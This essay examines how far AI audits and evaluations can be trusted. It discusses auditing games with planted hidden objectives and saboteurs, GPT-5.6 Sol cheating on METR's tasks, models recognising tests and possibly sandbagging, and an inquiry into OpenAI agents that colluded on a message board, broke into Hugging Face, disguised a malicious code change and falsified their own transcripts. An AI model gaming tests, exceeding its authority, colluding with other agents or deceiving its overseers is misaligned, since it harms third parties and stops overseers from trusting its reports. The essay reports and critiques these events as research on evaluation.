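In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person working with an auditing agent examine three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic and two harmless ones. The audit caught all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the others. Five models are too few to establish much. At 95% confidence, these results are compatible with a detection rate as low as 37% and a false-alarm rate of up to 78%. The researchers also had not trained the saboteurs to conceal what they were doing, so the result is little evidence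 about whether an audit would catch a model like the one in Marks's contest.

### Planted faults and ordinary ones

Researchers plant a fault by training a model on a narrow set of examples, which can leave traces that ordinary training would not. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) measured how much the training method matters. They planted three harmless habits in small models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a fixation on submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods, adjusted them so that each produced the habit about equally often, and then applied four white-box tools.

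One tool, the *activation oracle*, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It led to the right habit in 41.1% of cases on average for models that the researchers had trained directly. The average was 16.3% for models that had learned the habit only by imitating the outputs of a directly trained model, and 10.8% when the researchers used a more realistic method, mixing the habit into one stage of the model's ordinary training.

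The best results generally came from comparing the model's activations with those of a version from before the planting. Auditors of the most capable commercial models often have no clean version. The models in the study had only about a billion weights, and baking errors are very different from a concealed objective, but neither limit obviously makes the tools look worse than they are. *AuditBench* found a similar dependence on training method in a model 70 times as large.

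*How to train your model organism* (2026) points out that narrow training to plant an objective can also damage a model's general abilities and make its writing less natural, so results from that model may not carry over to an undamaged one.

The most direct test of the problem uses behaviour that nobody planted. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent look for unexpected replies to real users' prompts and then edit the prompts to find the cause. Google's Gemma model, for example, misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 replies. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min". When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 replies, so the misleading names had caused it.

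The researchers then tested whether interpretability tools help predict the result of such an edit without making it. They gave a capable model the conversation and a proposed edit, either alone or with one of three tools: sparse autoencoders, activation oracles, or the tool that turns activations into sentences. None of the tools improved the predictions, even when the researchers changed the model under study or the model making the predictions.

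Karvonen and colleagues attribute the contrast with auditing games to where the cause lies. A planted habit shows up in the activations as something unrelated to the conversation, such as reward models in the middle of a recipe, so an auditor can look for whatever doesn't belong. The cause of an ordinary reply is usually something in the prompt itself. The tools described both the names in the function and the error, but almost never connected the two. For edits that did change the behaviour, the sentence-writing tool stated a causal link in 0.6% of cases.

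Karvonen and colleagues also re-examined the successes reported for that tool. During Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6, an early version of the model answered some English prompts in Russian. The tool's sentences referred to a Russian-speaking user, which led the researchers to faulty training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. Karvonen and colleagues found that a Claude model could guess this cause, and the causes in the paper's three other published examples, from a description of the behaviour alone. Three of the four authors had also worked on the tool, which makes their criticism more credible.

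The negative result has limits. The predictor could only read activations, since changing them would come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. The test also covers only behaviour that an auditor can explain by editing a prompt, and she doesn't need the tools for such behaviour. The tools might still help find a concealed aim that no simple edit exposes, but nobody has a known case of such an aim from ordinary training to test them on.

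### What a failed search shows

The larger the share of hidden objectives an auditing method finds, the more reassuring a clean audit is. Suppose that one in ten models has a hidden objective, and that auditors find 42% of these objectives and never raise a false alarm. Among 1,000 models, they would miss 58 of the 100 with a hidden objective and correctly clear the other 900. A model that passes would therefore have a 58 in 958 chance of having a hidden objective, or about 6%, compared with 10% before the audit. That chance would fall to about 1% if auditors found 90% of hidden objectives, but would be 8% if they found 22%, as agents did on AuditBench's hardest models.

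The detection rates in this calculation come from planted faults. If faults from ordinary training are harder to find, a clean audit is weaker evidence than these figures suggest. The type of access matters too. In another auditing game, which Sheshadri and colleagues cite, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. Theorists have also proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that someone can plant behaviours that no feasible amount of testing will find.

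Auditing games can still rule out weak audit methods, because a method that fails on planted faults, where the auditors know there is something to find, is unlikely to do better on real ones. A developer whose audit finds nothing could also publish the method's detection rate on several kinds of planted model, as a laboratory reports how often a medical test misses a disease. This would give readers at least an optimistic estimate of what the audit could have missed.

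### Verdict on auditing games

| Kind of claim | Models with a planted fault | Models from ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Not in dispute, because the researchers carried out the training themselves | Not examined |
| Behaviour | Established by conversation for habits that show in most replies; often missed for those that need a particular subject or user | Established for the replies examined |
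| Frequency | Measured by the researchers on prompts written to bring out the behaviour; open for real use | Established only for single prompts, by repeating them |
| Cause | Established by the three teams that had training data; without the data, agents found it in at most 15% of attempts | Established for some replies by editing the prompt; open for concealed aims, because no confirmed case exists to test the tools on |
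| Absence | "The model has no hidden aim" is refuted where auditors found one; the fourth team's failure shows that a search can miss an aim that is there | Unsupported, because nobody knows how often the methods would find an aim that nobody planted |

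## METR's evaluation of a model that cheated on its tests

Researchers who run an auditing game know what the auditors should find, but no one knows in advance what a new commercial model can do. In June 2026 the evaluator METR published three estimates of the ability of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest more than 20 times the smallest. The model had cheated on some tasks, and the estimates differ only in how METR counted the cheating. Tests of how a model behaves have a related weakness, because a model that recognises a test may act differently than it does in use.

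### The time horizon

METR summarises a model's ability as a *50% time horizon*. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's paper on the measure, defines it as the time people typically take over tasks that the model completes half the time. As *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* explains, the calculation has three steps. METR records how long experts take over each task, estimates how the model's chance of success falls as that time grows, and finds the length at which the chance is 50%. A curve of this kind would be

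p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours, h is the horizon, and k sets how steeply the curve falls. If h is 8 hours and k is 1, the model completes 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks. The horizon measures difficulty. It is not how long the model runs, as eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out.

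Time horizon estimates are imprecise even when a model doesn't cheat. In November 2025, METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only 31 of the current suite's 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, so the estimate for a strong model depends on a small part of the suite. The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47% but barely changes how fast they double.

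### What METR received and what the model did

OpenAI gave METR access to the finished model and to a "railfree" version, apparently one with fewer safeguards. METR could also read the model's raw *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI also answered a questionnaire about risk and provided a guide to setting up its own *harness*, the software that gives a model tools and lets it work through a task in many steps. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's report.

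METR defines cheating as raising a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run on the same harness. It cautions that the wording of prompts and task instructions can also affect how often a model cheats.

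### Three estimates from the same attempts

| How METR counted the cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | Not given |

A hypothetical test suite shows how one choice can do this. It has ten tasks at each of four lengths, and a model tries each task once.

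| Human time | Solved honestly | Cheated | Failed | Success rate if cheating is failure | If left out | If success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 9 | 0 | 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 4 hours | 7 | 1 | 2 | 70% | 78% | 80% |
| 16 hours | 3 | 4 | 3 | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| 64 hours | 0 | 8 | 2 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

If cheating counts as failure, the success rate falls to 50% at a task length between 4 and 16 hours, which puts the horizon at about 8 hours. If the evaluator excludes the cheating attempts, the horizon is 16 hours, and the success rate on the longest tasks is based on two attempts. If cheating counts as success, the rate never falls to 50%, so the horizon is beyond the longest tasks in the suite and its value depends only on the shape of the fitted curve. The scoring choice has a large effect because the model cheats mostly on long tasks, which determine a strong model's horizon.

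METR's data had the same weaknesses. Leaving out the cheating removed every attempt at several informative long tasks, so the second interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. The 270-hour estimate is well beyond the range in which METR trusts its suite. The first estimate looks the most solid, but its interval leaves out uncertainty about which scoring rule to use, and it contains neither of the other two estimates. METR concluded that none of the three was a robust measurement of the model's capabilities.

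The choice also determines how the model ranks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that a horizon of 11.3 hours puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of both. Horizons have recently doubled about every four months, so the 24-fold difference between the estimates equals about 18 months of progress.

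Each rule assumes something about what the model could have done without cheating. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly. Results from BrowseComp, a test of web research, give some evidence against this. The changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 records that better detection turned up 11 unintended solutions in the results of a multi-agent set-up. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems, and 8 of the 11 answers were still correct. For the single-agent result, it simply marked three such answers wrong. Both scores fell by only 0.24 points because cheating was rare, but the two rules would have produced very different scores if it had been common.

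Counting cheating as success assumes that finding a leaked answer takes the same ability as doing the work, but someone who wants working software needs a model that can do the work. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating assumes that the remaining attempts resemble them. Fixing the task and running it again avoids the assumptions behind all three of METR's estimates, but it takes more time, and the model may find another flaw. None of the three estimates comes from such a rerun, and all of them count any cheating that METR failed to notice as honest success.

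METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models and would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The judgement is plausible, but OpenAI, the company under evaluation, supplied the scores, and a trend is least useful for detecting a model that departs from it.

Checking for cheating had also changed an earlier result. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours, but fell to about 6 after people reviewed the successful attempts and disqualified some.

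### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness can distort test results. A model may hide a dangerous skill and score too low, which evaluators call *sandbagging*, or it may behave well only when tested and look safer than it is.

Some evidence that models know when they are being tested comes from what they write. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published a study in which the rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. The result shows that training can produce such a rise, but a single run cannot show how common it is.

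Apollo later tested whether OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would sandbag. It gave the model reason to believe that high scores might block its release or lead to retraining that removes its abilities. The model answered 100% of the questions correctly in two versions of the test and 99.6% in a third. But Apollo found at least moderate signs in the model's written reasoning that it suspected an alignment test in 52% of these samples, against 0% of comparison samples. OpenAI reports both results and rightly treats the model's suspicion as a reason for caution about its high scores. The model may have no tendency to sandbag, or it may have recognized the purpose of the test.

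Anthropic's 2026 system cards, the documents it publishes with each model, report similar signs. Opus 4.6 mentioned testing less often than its predecessor, but *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on the card, quotes Anthropic's warning that the model can often tell a test from real use even when it doesn't write this down. Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 voiced awareness of testing significantly more than earlier models. It also found significant rates of awareness and of reasoning about grading in Mythos 5, "not always verbalized". Counting mentions is therefore a poor way to compare models. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that this model made about 30% more such comments than Opus 4.6, and that Anthropic attributed the rise mainly to more refusals and to new phrasing in them.

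Apollo also tested Opus 4.6 before its release. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critique of the same system card, reports that Apollo could not produce meaningful results because the model was too aware of being evaluated, and criticises Anthropic for treating this as minor. The critique relies on Anthropic's description of Apollo's work, so it is weak evidence of what Apollo tried. If the critique is right, Apollo's testing is not evidence for or against the model, but a reader who knows only that an outside organisation tested the model could easily assume it passed.

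How much awareness matters depends on where it occurs. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share r of real cases, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share a of the test cases, the test will measure

r × (1 − a)

Anthropic's analysis of Mythos Preview's activations suggested that the model considered that it might be being tested in about 29% of transcripts. If those were a random 29% and the model behaved well in all of them, the test would miss less than a third of the misbehaviour. But the clear cases of suspicion in the model's written reasoning came mainly from scenarios that hinted at testing and from the most extreme ones, such as one in which a misaligned AI has stolen the model. Testers use extreme scenarios to look for the worst behaviour. If a model recognised 95% of them as tests and behaved well in those, the measured rate of misbehaviour would be only a twentieth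 of the real rate.

### Remedies and what they assume

The most direct remedy is to make tests more realistic. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that Anthropic extended its behaviour tests for the model, released in September 2026, to longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents, and adds that the testing "still has limits". Impossible tasks are a useful check on cheating because any reported success must be false. Realistic tests depend on testers imitating real use closely enough to deceive the model, and testers have to guess which details give a test away. As models get better at reading in general, they will probably get better at spotting those details.

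OpenAI also shared with METR incidents that its monitoring had found while staff used GPT-5.6 Sol inside the company, including attempts to tell another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found this reassuring because a company that catches such incidents would probably also catch a model that systematically sought power. That inference seems weak to the extent that the misbehaviour was easy to see. METR says it might worry more if a later model showed far fewer faults, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. It considers this impossible to check with traditional testing before release, because doing so requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

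METR has since proposed a way for outsiders to analyse a developer's internal incidents and ask whether training may be suppressing evidence of something worse. The method assumes the company's monitors detect the incidents and the company hands over all of them. It also works only once the model is in use, even if just by the company's own staff.

Data from real use can also correct a capability score. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that internal data from OpenAI and Google show models handling much shorter tasks in real work than benchmark time horizons imply. He attributes the gap to benchmarks favouring tasks that a program can mark right or wrong. But staff choose which tasks to give the models, so the data reflect their habits as well as the models' abilities.

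Evaluators found much of the evidence above by reading the model's written reasoning. OpenAI has given METR and Apollo access to such reasoning since GPT-5. Auditors who rely on it assume that it fairly records what led to the answer. METR therefore credits OpenAI for not training against the chain of thought, since doing so would pressure the model to conceal its intentions. However, written reasoning is becoming less dependable as evidence.

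The remaining option is to examine activations, as in the 29% estimate for Mythos Preview. This requires white-box access and assumes that researchers have identified the right pattern, but a commercial model has no known answer to check that against. Researchers can also suppress the pattern and see what changes. Anthropic did this with Opus 4.6 in its automated behaviour audits and its tests of deception and sycophancy, among others. If a model misbehaves more often with the pattern suppressed, ordinary tests may have understated the problem. But the increase could be a side effect of disturbing the model, like the false confessions in AuditBench.

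### What a valid test has to show

In its May 2026 guidance, published a month before METR's report, OpenAI asks evaluators to state which of three claims a test supports, since each needs a different set-up. To show what a model can do, they should use the strongest harness and budget that a capable user would have. To compare models, they should hold the tasks, scoring and budget fixed and use the same harness or set of harnesses. To test safeguards, they should mount the strongest credible attack that fits the adversary they have in mind.

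The amount of text a model is allowed to use can by itself change a test result. When the UK AI Security Institute let models use ten times as much text in a simulated cyberattack, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI concludes that a score like this describes performance under the budget used and should not be reported as the most the model can do.

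It cites METR's time horizon as a good example of a fixed set-up for comparison. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows a limit of that approach. Under METR's standard rule, two equally able models get different horizons if one cheats more, even with identical tasks and an identical harness.

Under the guidance, evaluators should also check for cheating, refusals, test answers that the model has already seen, broken tasks and sandbagging, and report how confirmed cases changed the score. METR did this for GPT-5.6 Sol by publishing all three estimates, which is more useful to a reader than a single number with a footnote. But the guidance does not settle which scoring rule is right. An OpenAI note also leaves open how outsiders should test for misalignment, the kind of testing that evaluation awareness undermines most.

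METR's September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 did not depend on one number. METR (2026) asked whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR had ten business days of access and used five tasks, including a constrained contest to train a small language model quickly and a test of judging conceptual arguments. Diario TI's *Anthropic presenta Claude Opus 5.5* reports that the model made moderate gains over an earlier Claude model, showed weaknesses on long tasks that a human specialist would probably not have shown, and was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

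METR said it had not tried to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies or to judge the model's alignment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 describes the external testing as "consistent with" its own conclusion about AI research. That wording is accurate, but the agreement is based on five tasks, which is weaker support than a reader might suppose.

In November METR extended its suite to much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds in the second half of its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes one task in which models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers, who scored them, judged none useful. A task that a person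 must judge has no hidden answer file for a model to find, which removes one kind of cheating, but it takes more work to mark and two judges may disagree.

According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models at nearly twice the earlier pace. METR warned that the index behind this estimate covers tasks that are easy to verify and might overstate the real gain. It considered employees' own estimates, of up to 12 times, very weak evidence because people gave them with little effort and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

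### Verdict on cheating and evaluation awareness

| Kind of claim | Capability tests of GPT-5.6 Sol | Behaviour tests that a model may recognise |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Open; METR relied on OpenAI's account of its monitoring and its incidents | Not examined |
| Behaviour | Established that the model cheated on some tasks; open how much cheating METR missed | Established for the replies examined, such as GPT-5.5's correct answers |
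| Frequency | Open; the rate of success on long tasks depends on the scoring rule | Open for real use, because awareness may be commonest in the scenarios that matter most |
| Cause | Open whether the model cheated because it could not do the task or because cheating was easier; prompts may also contribute | Open whether good behaviour came from the model's tendencies or from recognising the test; suppressing internal signals could help to separate the two, but may disturb the model in other ways |
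| Absence | "The model cannot automate AI research" is METR's judgement, based on other benchmarks and the trend and not on the time horizon | "The model never sandbags" is unsupported, because a model that recognises the test could pass it anyway |

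## How outsiders investigated the Hugging Face incident

A month after METR published its three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI agents that were cheating on a different test broke into a real company. OpenAI invited outside researchers to study what the agents had done. The researchers received a large amount of raw evidence but had only six days at OpenAI's premises to examine it. The agents had falsified some of the evidence, and the researchers had to rely on a model that had taken part in the attack to read most of it.

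### What happened in July 2026

On 7 July 2026 OpenAI began running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into software through a particular flaw and bring back a hidden string of text, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a shared place to leave messages and used it to look for ways to cheat. From 11 July about 700 of these agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and reached private data. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July and disclosed the attack three days later. A week after the disclosure, OpenAI's president told journalists that the company was still investigating, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026).

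### The terms of the investigation

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, who works for Redwood Research, was on contract to METR. Both are research organisations. The three describe the terms of their work in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). On 29 July they agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, how they collaborated, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question. None of the questions came with a criterion for judging the answers, so the work was closer to an accident inquiry than to an audit as ISO defines one.

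OpenAI limited the outside investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July, and nearly all the evidence comes from that week. OpenAI has said that agents used unsanctioned message boards in training from May onwards and went further into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but the agreement excluded both. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of the company's own investigation.

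The investigators planned two days on site but spent six, over three visits. About 95% of the attacking agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI calls its "highly-persistent internal model", and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators could not query the research model. OpenAI told them that it had locked the model away after the incident and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for data, and they spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers.

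OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and removed some context about how it trained and used the main model. According to the first page, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted. METR took no payment, but the investigators used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI.

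The outside investigators published their report on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own, which they had not seen. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes their work as a third-party assessment that informed its analysis. A reader of that report alone might think outsiders had confirmed OpenAI's account, but the agreement did not cover confirming it either.

### What the investigators established

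The outside investigators had two main sources. One was a copy of the message board with about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files that agents had split up to share. Reassembled, the entries made up more than 70,000 messages and files. The other source was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and chain of thought.

The number of participants is among the most reliable findings, because OpenAI collected most of the transcripts with a plain text search for the board's name. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* gives the number as "thousands", which is too high for the board but not for the test as a whole. The figure of 700 attackers is less certain because it comes from a language model's analysis of the transcripts.

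To find out whether transcripts were missing, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board and had AI agents search the transcripts for the author of each. The agents found the exact action that wrote the message in 93 cases, a likely author in six, and no author in one. At 95% confidence, one miss in 100 is compatible with up to about 4.7% of messages coming from agents whose transcripts were missing. Wijk and colleagues put the coverage at "well over 95%", which is slightly more than this sample alone can support. The check also covers only the main board. Agents exchanged some information elsewhere, including on outside services, and the search would miss an agent that used only those channels.

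An earlier version of the same check changed the course of the investigation. On the first visit, OpenAI provided about 280 transcripts, which its staff had selected for signs of the attack. The investigators later took 15 messages about Hugging Face from the board and could trace only three to their authors. OpenAI repeated the test on about 300 such messages, traced a quarter of them, and invited the investigators back to study a much fuller set of transcripts. If they had stopped after the two planned days, their report would have covered only a minority of the agents' activity.

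In the fuller set, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and over 90% of them took part. Many recognised in their reasoning that nobody had authorised the attack. One wrote that "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope" but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. Another judged the attack malicious and stayed out. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

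Even within the agreed week, the investigators don't know why a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same time early on 12 July. They also couldn't rule out that agents had altered the message board, because agents had administrator rights over the system that held it by 19 July and OpenAI didn't copy it until 20 July. The investigators found several failed attempts to delete or edit messages but no successful ones, so they consider material changes unlikely.

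### What the agents were after

The agents searched Hugging Face largely for clues about how they would be scored. Cotra recalls in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) that before the investigation she assumed they had gone there to steal answers, as press accounts did at the time. But within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They had also read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so their flags would have passed anyway.

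The investigators tested this explanation on the 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. AI agents read the transcripts and tagged the reasons each one gave:

| Reason expressed | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
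| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

One agent could have several reasons, so the counts of 97 and 89 are weak evidence of which mattered more. When the analysis agent chose a single main reason for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check these labels in detail, and they suspect that the two groups overlap, since an agent might seek the records to learn how the scorer worked.

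The labels also depend on the agents' written reasoning, which may leave out what drove them. Their actions provide better evidence. The agents kept working on the scorer for days after they had the answers, and some gave up their own chance of passing to run risky experiments that could help only the others. That is hard to explain if they wanted only the answers.

### Records that the agents had falsified

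At least 96 of the transcripts, a little over 7%, contain false entries. These entries show an agent running one command when something else had happened on the machine. In one transcript, an agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL" and then pause, but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST", with no pause.

Cotra writes that the team discovered the tampering on its second-to-last day. An earlier search for deception had missed it. The investigators came across examples while following up on that search, and then had a model check every transcript for tampering. This second search missed some cases they already knew about, including one by the agent that founded the message board, so the count of 96 is a minimum.

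Every false entry the investigators found was a small, obvious test. This is only mildly reassuring, because obvious tests are the easiest to find. Their better argument is that they would expect to see some cases between a crude trial and a falsification that leaves no trace, and they saw none. They also found no agent that had rewritten earlier parts of its real transcript, although many wanted to. This is fairly convincing for the week they studied, but it doesn't cover the following days, when agents gained more control over OpenAI's systems.

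In the experiment that Zhao cites, a log kept outside the agent's software revealed every attempt at tampering. OpenAI's transcripts were also out of the agents' reach, and the agents understood that the log files they could edit were not the real record. But they could still put false results into the real record as it was being written. Storing a log elsewhere protects existing entries but doesn't make them true, and legal duties to keep logs have the same limit.

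A record written by someone else would be a better check on the transcripts. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face's own forensic analysis counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. The date Hugging Face cut off the agents matches the transcripts. Comparing its records with the transcripts action by action would be a much harder test, because falsified transcripts would pass only if the agents had falsified Hugging Face's records in the same way.

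The transcripts also had more ordinary gaps. Resets of the agents' computing environments had erased the records of perhaps 3% to 4% of their activity. Individual actions had no timestamps, so the investigators estimated the times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. Where they could check an estimate, the median error was 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours. The overall sequence of events is probably sound, but two particular actions may be in the wrong order.

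### Leaving the reading to a model

Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, compares the length of the transcripts to 10,000 typical novels, which would take a person 27 years to read at one a day. This estimate is probably too low, since it implies about eight novels per transcript, or roughly a million tokens (the fragments of words that models process), and many transcripts ran to several million tokens.

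The investigators therefore had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts, search them for particular kinds of behaviour and write up the results. These analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages. People read many of the board's messages and some parts of the transcripts, but the analysis agents had usually chosen those parts.

The agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues think that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most such errors.

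They also found a bias in the analysis agents. An attacking agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent that wrote this up did not make clear that the change was malicious and deceptive. A second analysis agent suggested that the first may have overstated the problem, partly because the attacker had approval from the message board that the other attackers used. Albergotti compares this reasoning to excusing a bank robber because his accomplices approved the robbery.

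GPT-5.6 Sol could also have deliberately deceived the investigators. It had taken part in the attack, and they worried that reading about agents colluding might make it more likely to collude. They noticed no lies, but aren't confident that they would have. Cotra told Axios that the team does not believe the model deceived them but cannot confirm this.

The model's known bias toward excusing agents like itself affects some findings much more than others. The size of the message board comes from counting entries, so bias can't change it much. The finding that agents only rarely tried to deceive humans is the most vulnerable, because it depends on the model reporting their bad conduct. Researchers could have estimated how much the model missed by mixing in transcripts with known deception, as auditing games do with planted faults, or by giving a sample to another developer's model, but the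 team did not have time for either.

### Was it a real investigation?

Critics replied that OpenAI got credit for an independent investigation without undergoing one. Three people had six days to investigate. The agreement excluded the months when the behaviour developed and the days when agents went deepest into OpenAI's systems. The team could not run the main model, and OpenAI could remove text from the report. Critics also pointed out that METR depends on OpenAI's goodwill for access to the next incident.

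The report itself supports the last objection. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that METR relies on good relationships with companies and that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in. This affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions and deserve credit for the admission, but it makes their praise of the arrangement as an "excellent precedent" less convincing.

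Some critics thought the team should have withdrawn when it learned that agents had been coordinating before the main period began. The one transcript the team received from before 6 July shows an agent discovering a message board. On 6 July OpenAI replaced the system that held the earlier messages, which erased them. The team therefore had little evidence of how the behaviour began.

Withdrawing would have left the public to rely on OpenAI's own account. By staying, the team got four times as many transcripts as at first, corrected the common view of the motive and found the false entries. It also published the limits of its work, so readers can see which questions nobody examined. The criticism is right about causes and safeguards, but it is much weaker as an objection to the account of what the agents did between 7 and 13 July.

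### What an inquiry into causes would need

METR had proposed a fuller investigation on 28 July, the day before it agreed to the narrower one. In The Decoder's summary of the proposal, companies would record incidents systematically, and independent researchers would lead or closely review the investigation of the worst ones. Investigators would ask whether the misbehaviour came from particular training runs, whether it appeared suddenly, whether the developer's planned remedies address the cause, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR expects such an investigation to take weeks or months, and sees narrower ones as a way to publish basic facts sooner.

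The access METR asked for differs from what it got mainly in the items that bear on cause:

| What METR's proposal calls for | What the team had |
|---|---|
| Running every model involved, to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol only; the main model was locked away |
| Complete transcripts, or the test environments | Transcripts with a little over 90% of the activity on the main board from 7 to 13 July |
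| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Searching the training data for similar incidents | Not available |
| For a still deeper inquiry, removing parts of the training data to see what changes | Not available |

The missing items matter because the report contains plausible causes that nobody could test. An estimated 30% to 40% of ExploitGym's tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way, and the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually been given one of these tasks. One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they followed requests from strangers on a message board. An experimenter could test these explanations by running the main model on solvable tasks alone, or by comparing it with a version trained without the collaboration exercises. The hospital researchers established a cause in a similar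 way, by retraining their model with one thing changed.

Retraining a large language model is far more expensive. A rerun may not reproduce an event that arose from 1,200 agents finding one another, and the model might detect that the rerun is a test. Searching the training records would avoid both problems. It could show how often similar behaviour had appeared and whether training had rewarded it, though only a controlled experiment could show that the reward caused the behaviour. METR had already documented 44 incidents of agents acting against their users' intentions at several companies, so investigators would have examples to search for.

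### Verdict on the investigation

| Kind of claim | Established | Left open, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Process | OpenAI eventually supplied transcripts from nearly all the agents that wrote on the main board | Whether its safeguards and its own investigation were adequate, because the agreement excluded them |
| Behaviour | About 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 attacked Hugging Face | Activity outside the agreed week; falsified entries too subtle for the searches to find |
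| Frequency | Over 90% of the agents already established on the board joined the attack | How often agents behave like this in other tests or in ordinary use, because the agreement excluded any wider pattern |
| Cause | Interest in the scorer fits both the agents' reasoning and their actions | What in training produced the behaviour, because the team had neither the main model nor the training data |
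| Absence | "The agents never tried to deceive people" is refuted by the misleading descriptions they gave to malicious changes | "No agent rewrote its past record" and "the analysis model did not mislead the investigators" are unsupported, because a successful deception might leave nothing to find |

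## OpenAI's embedded assessors and who sets the terms of access

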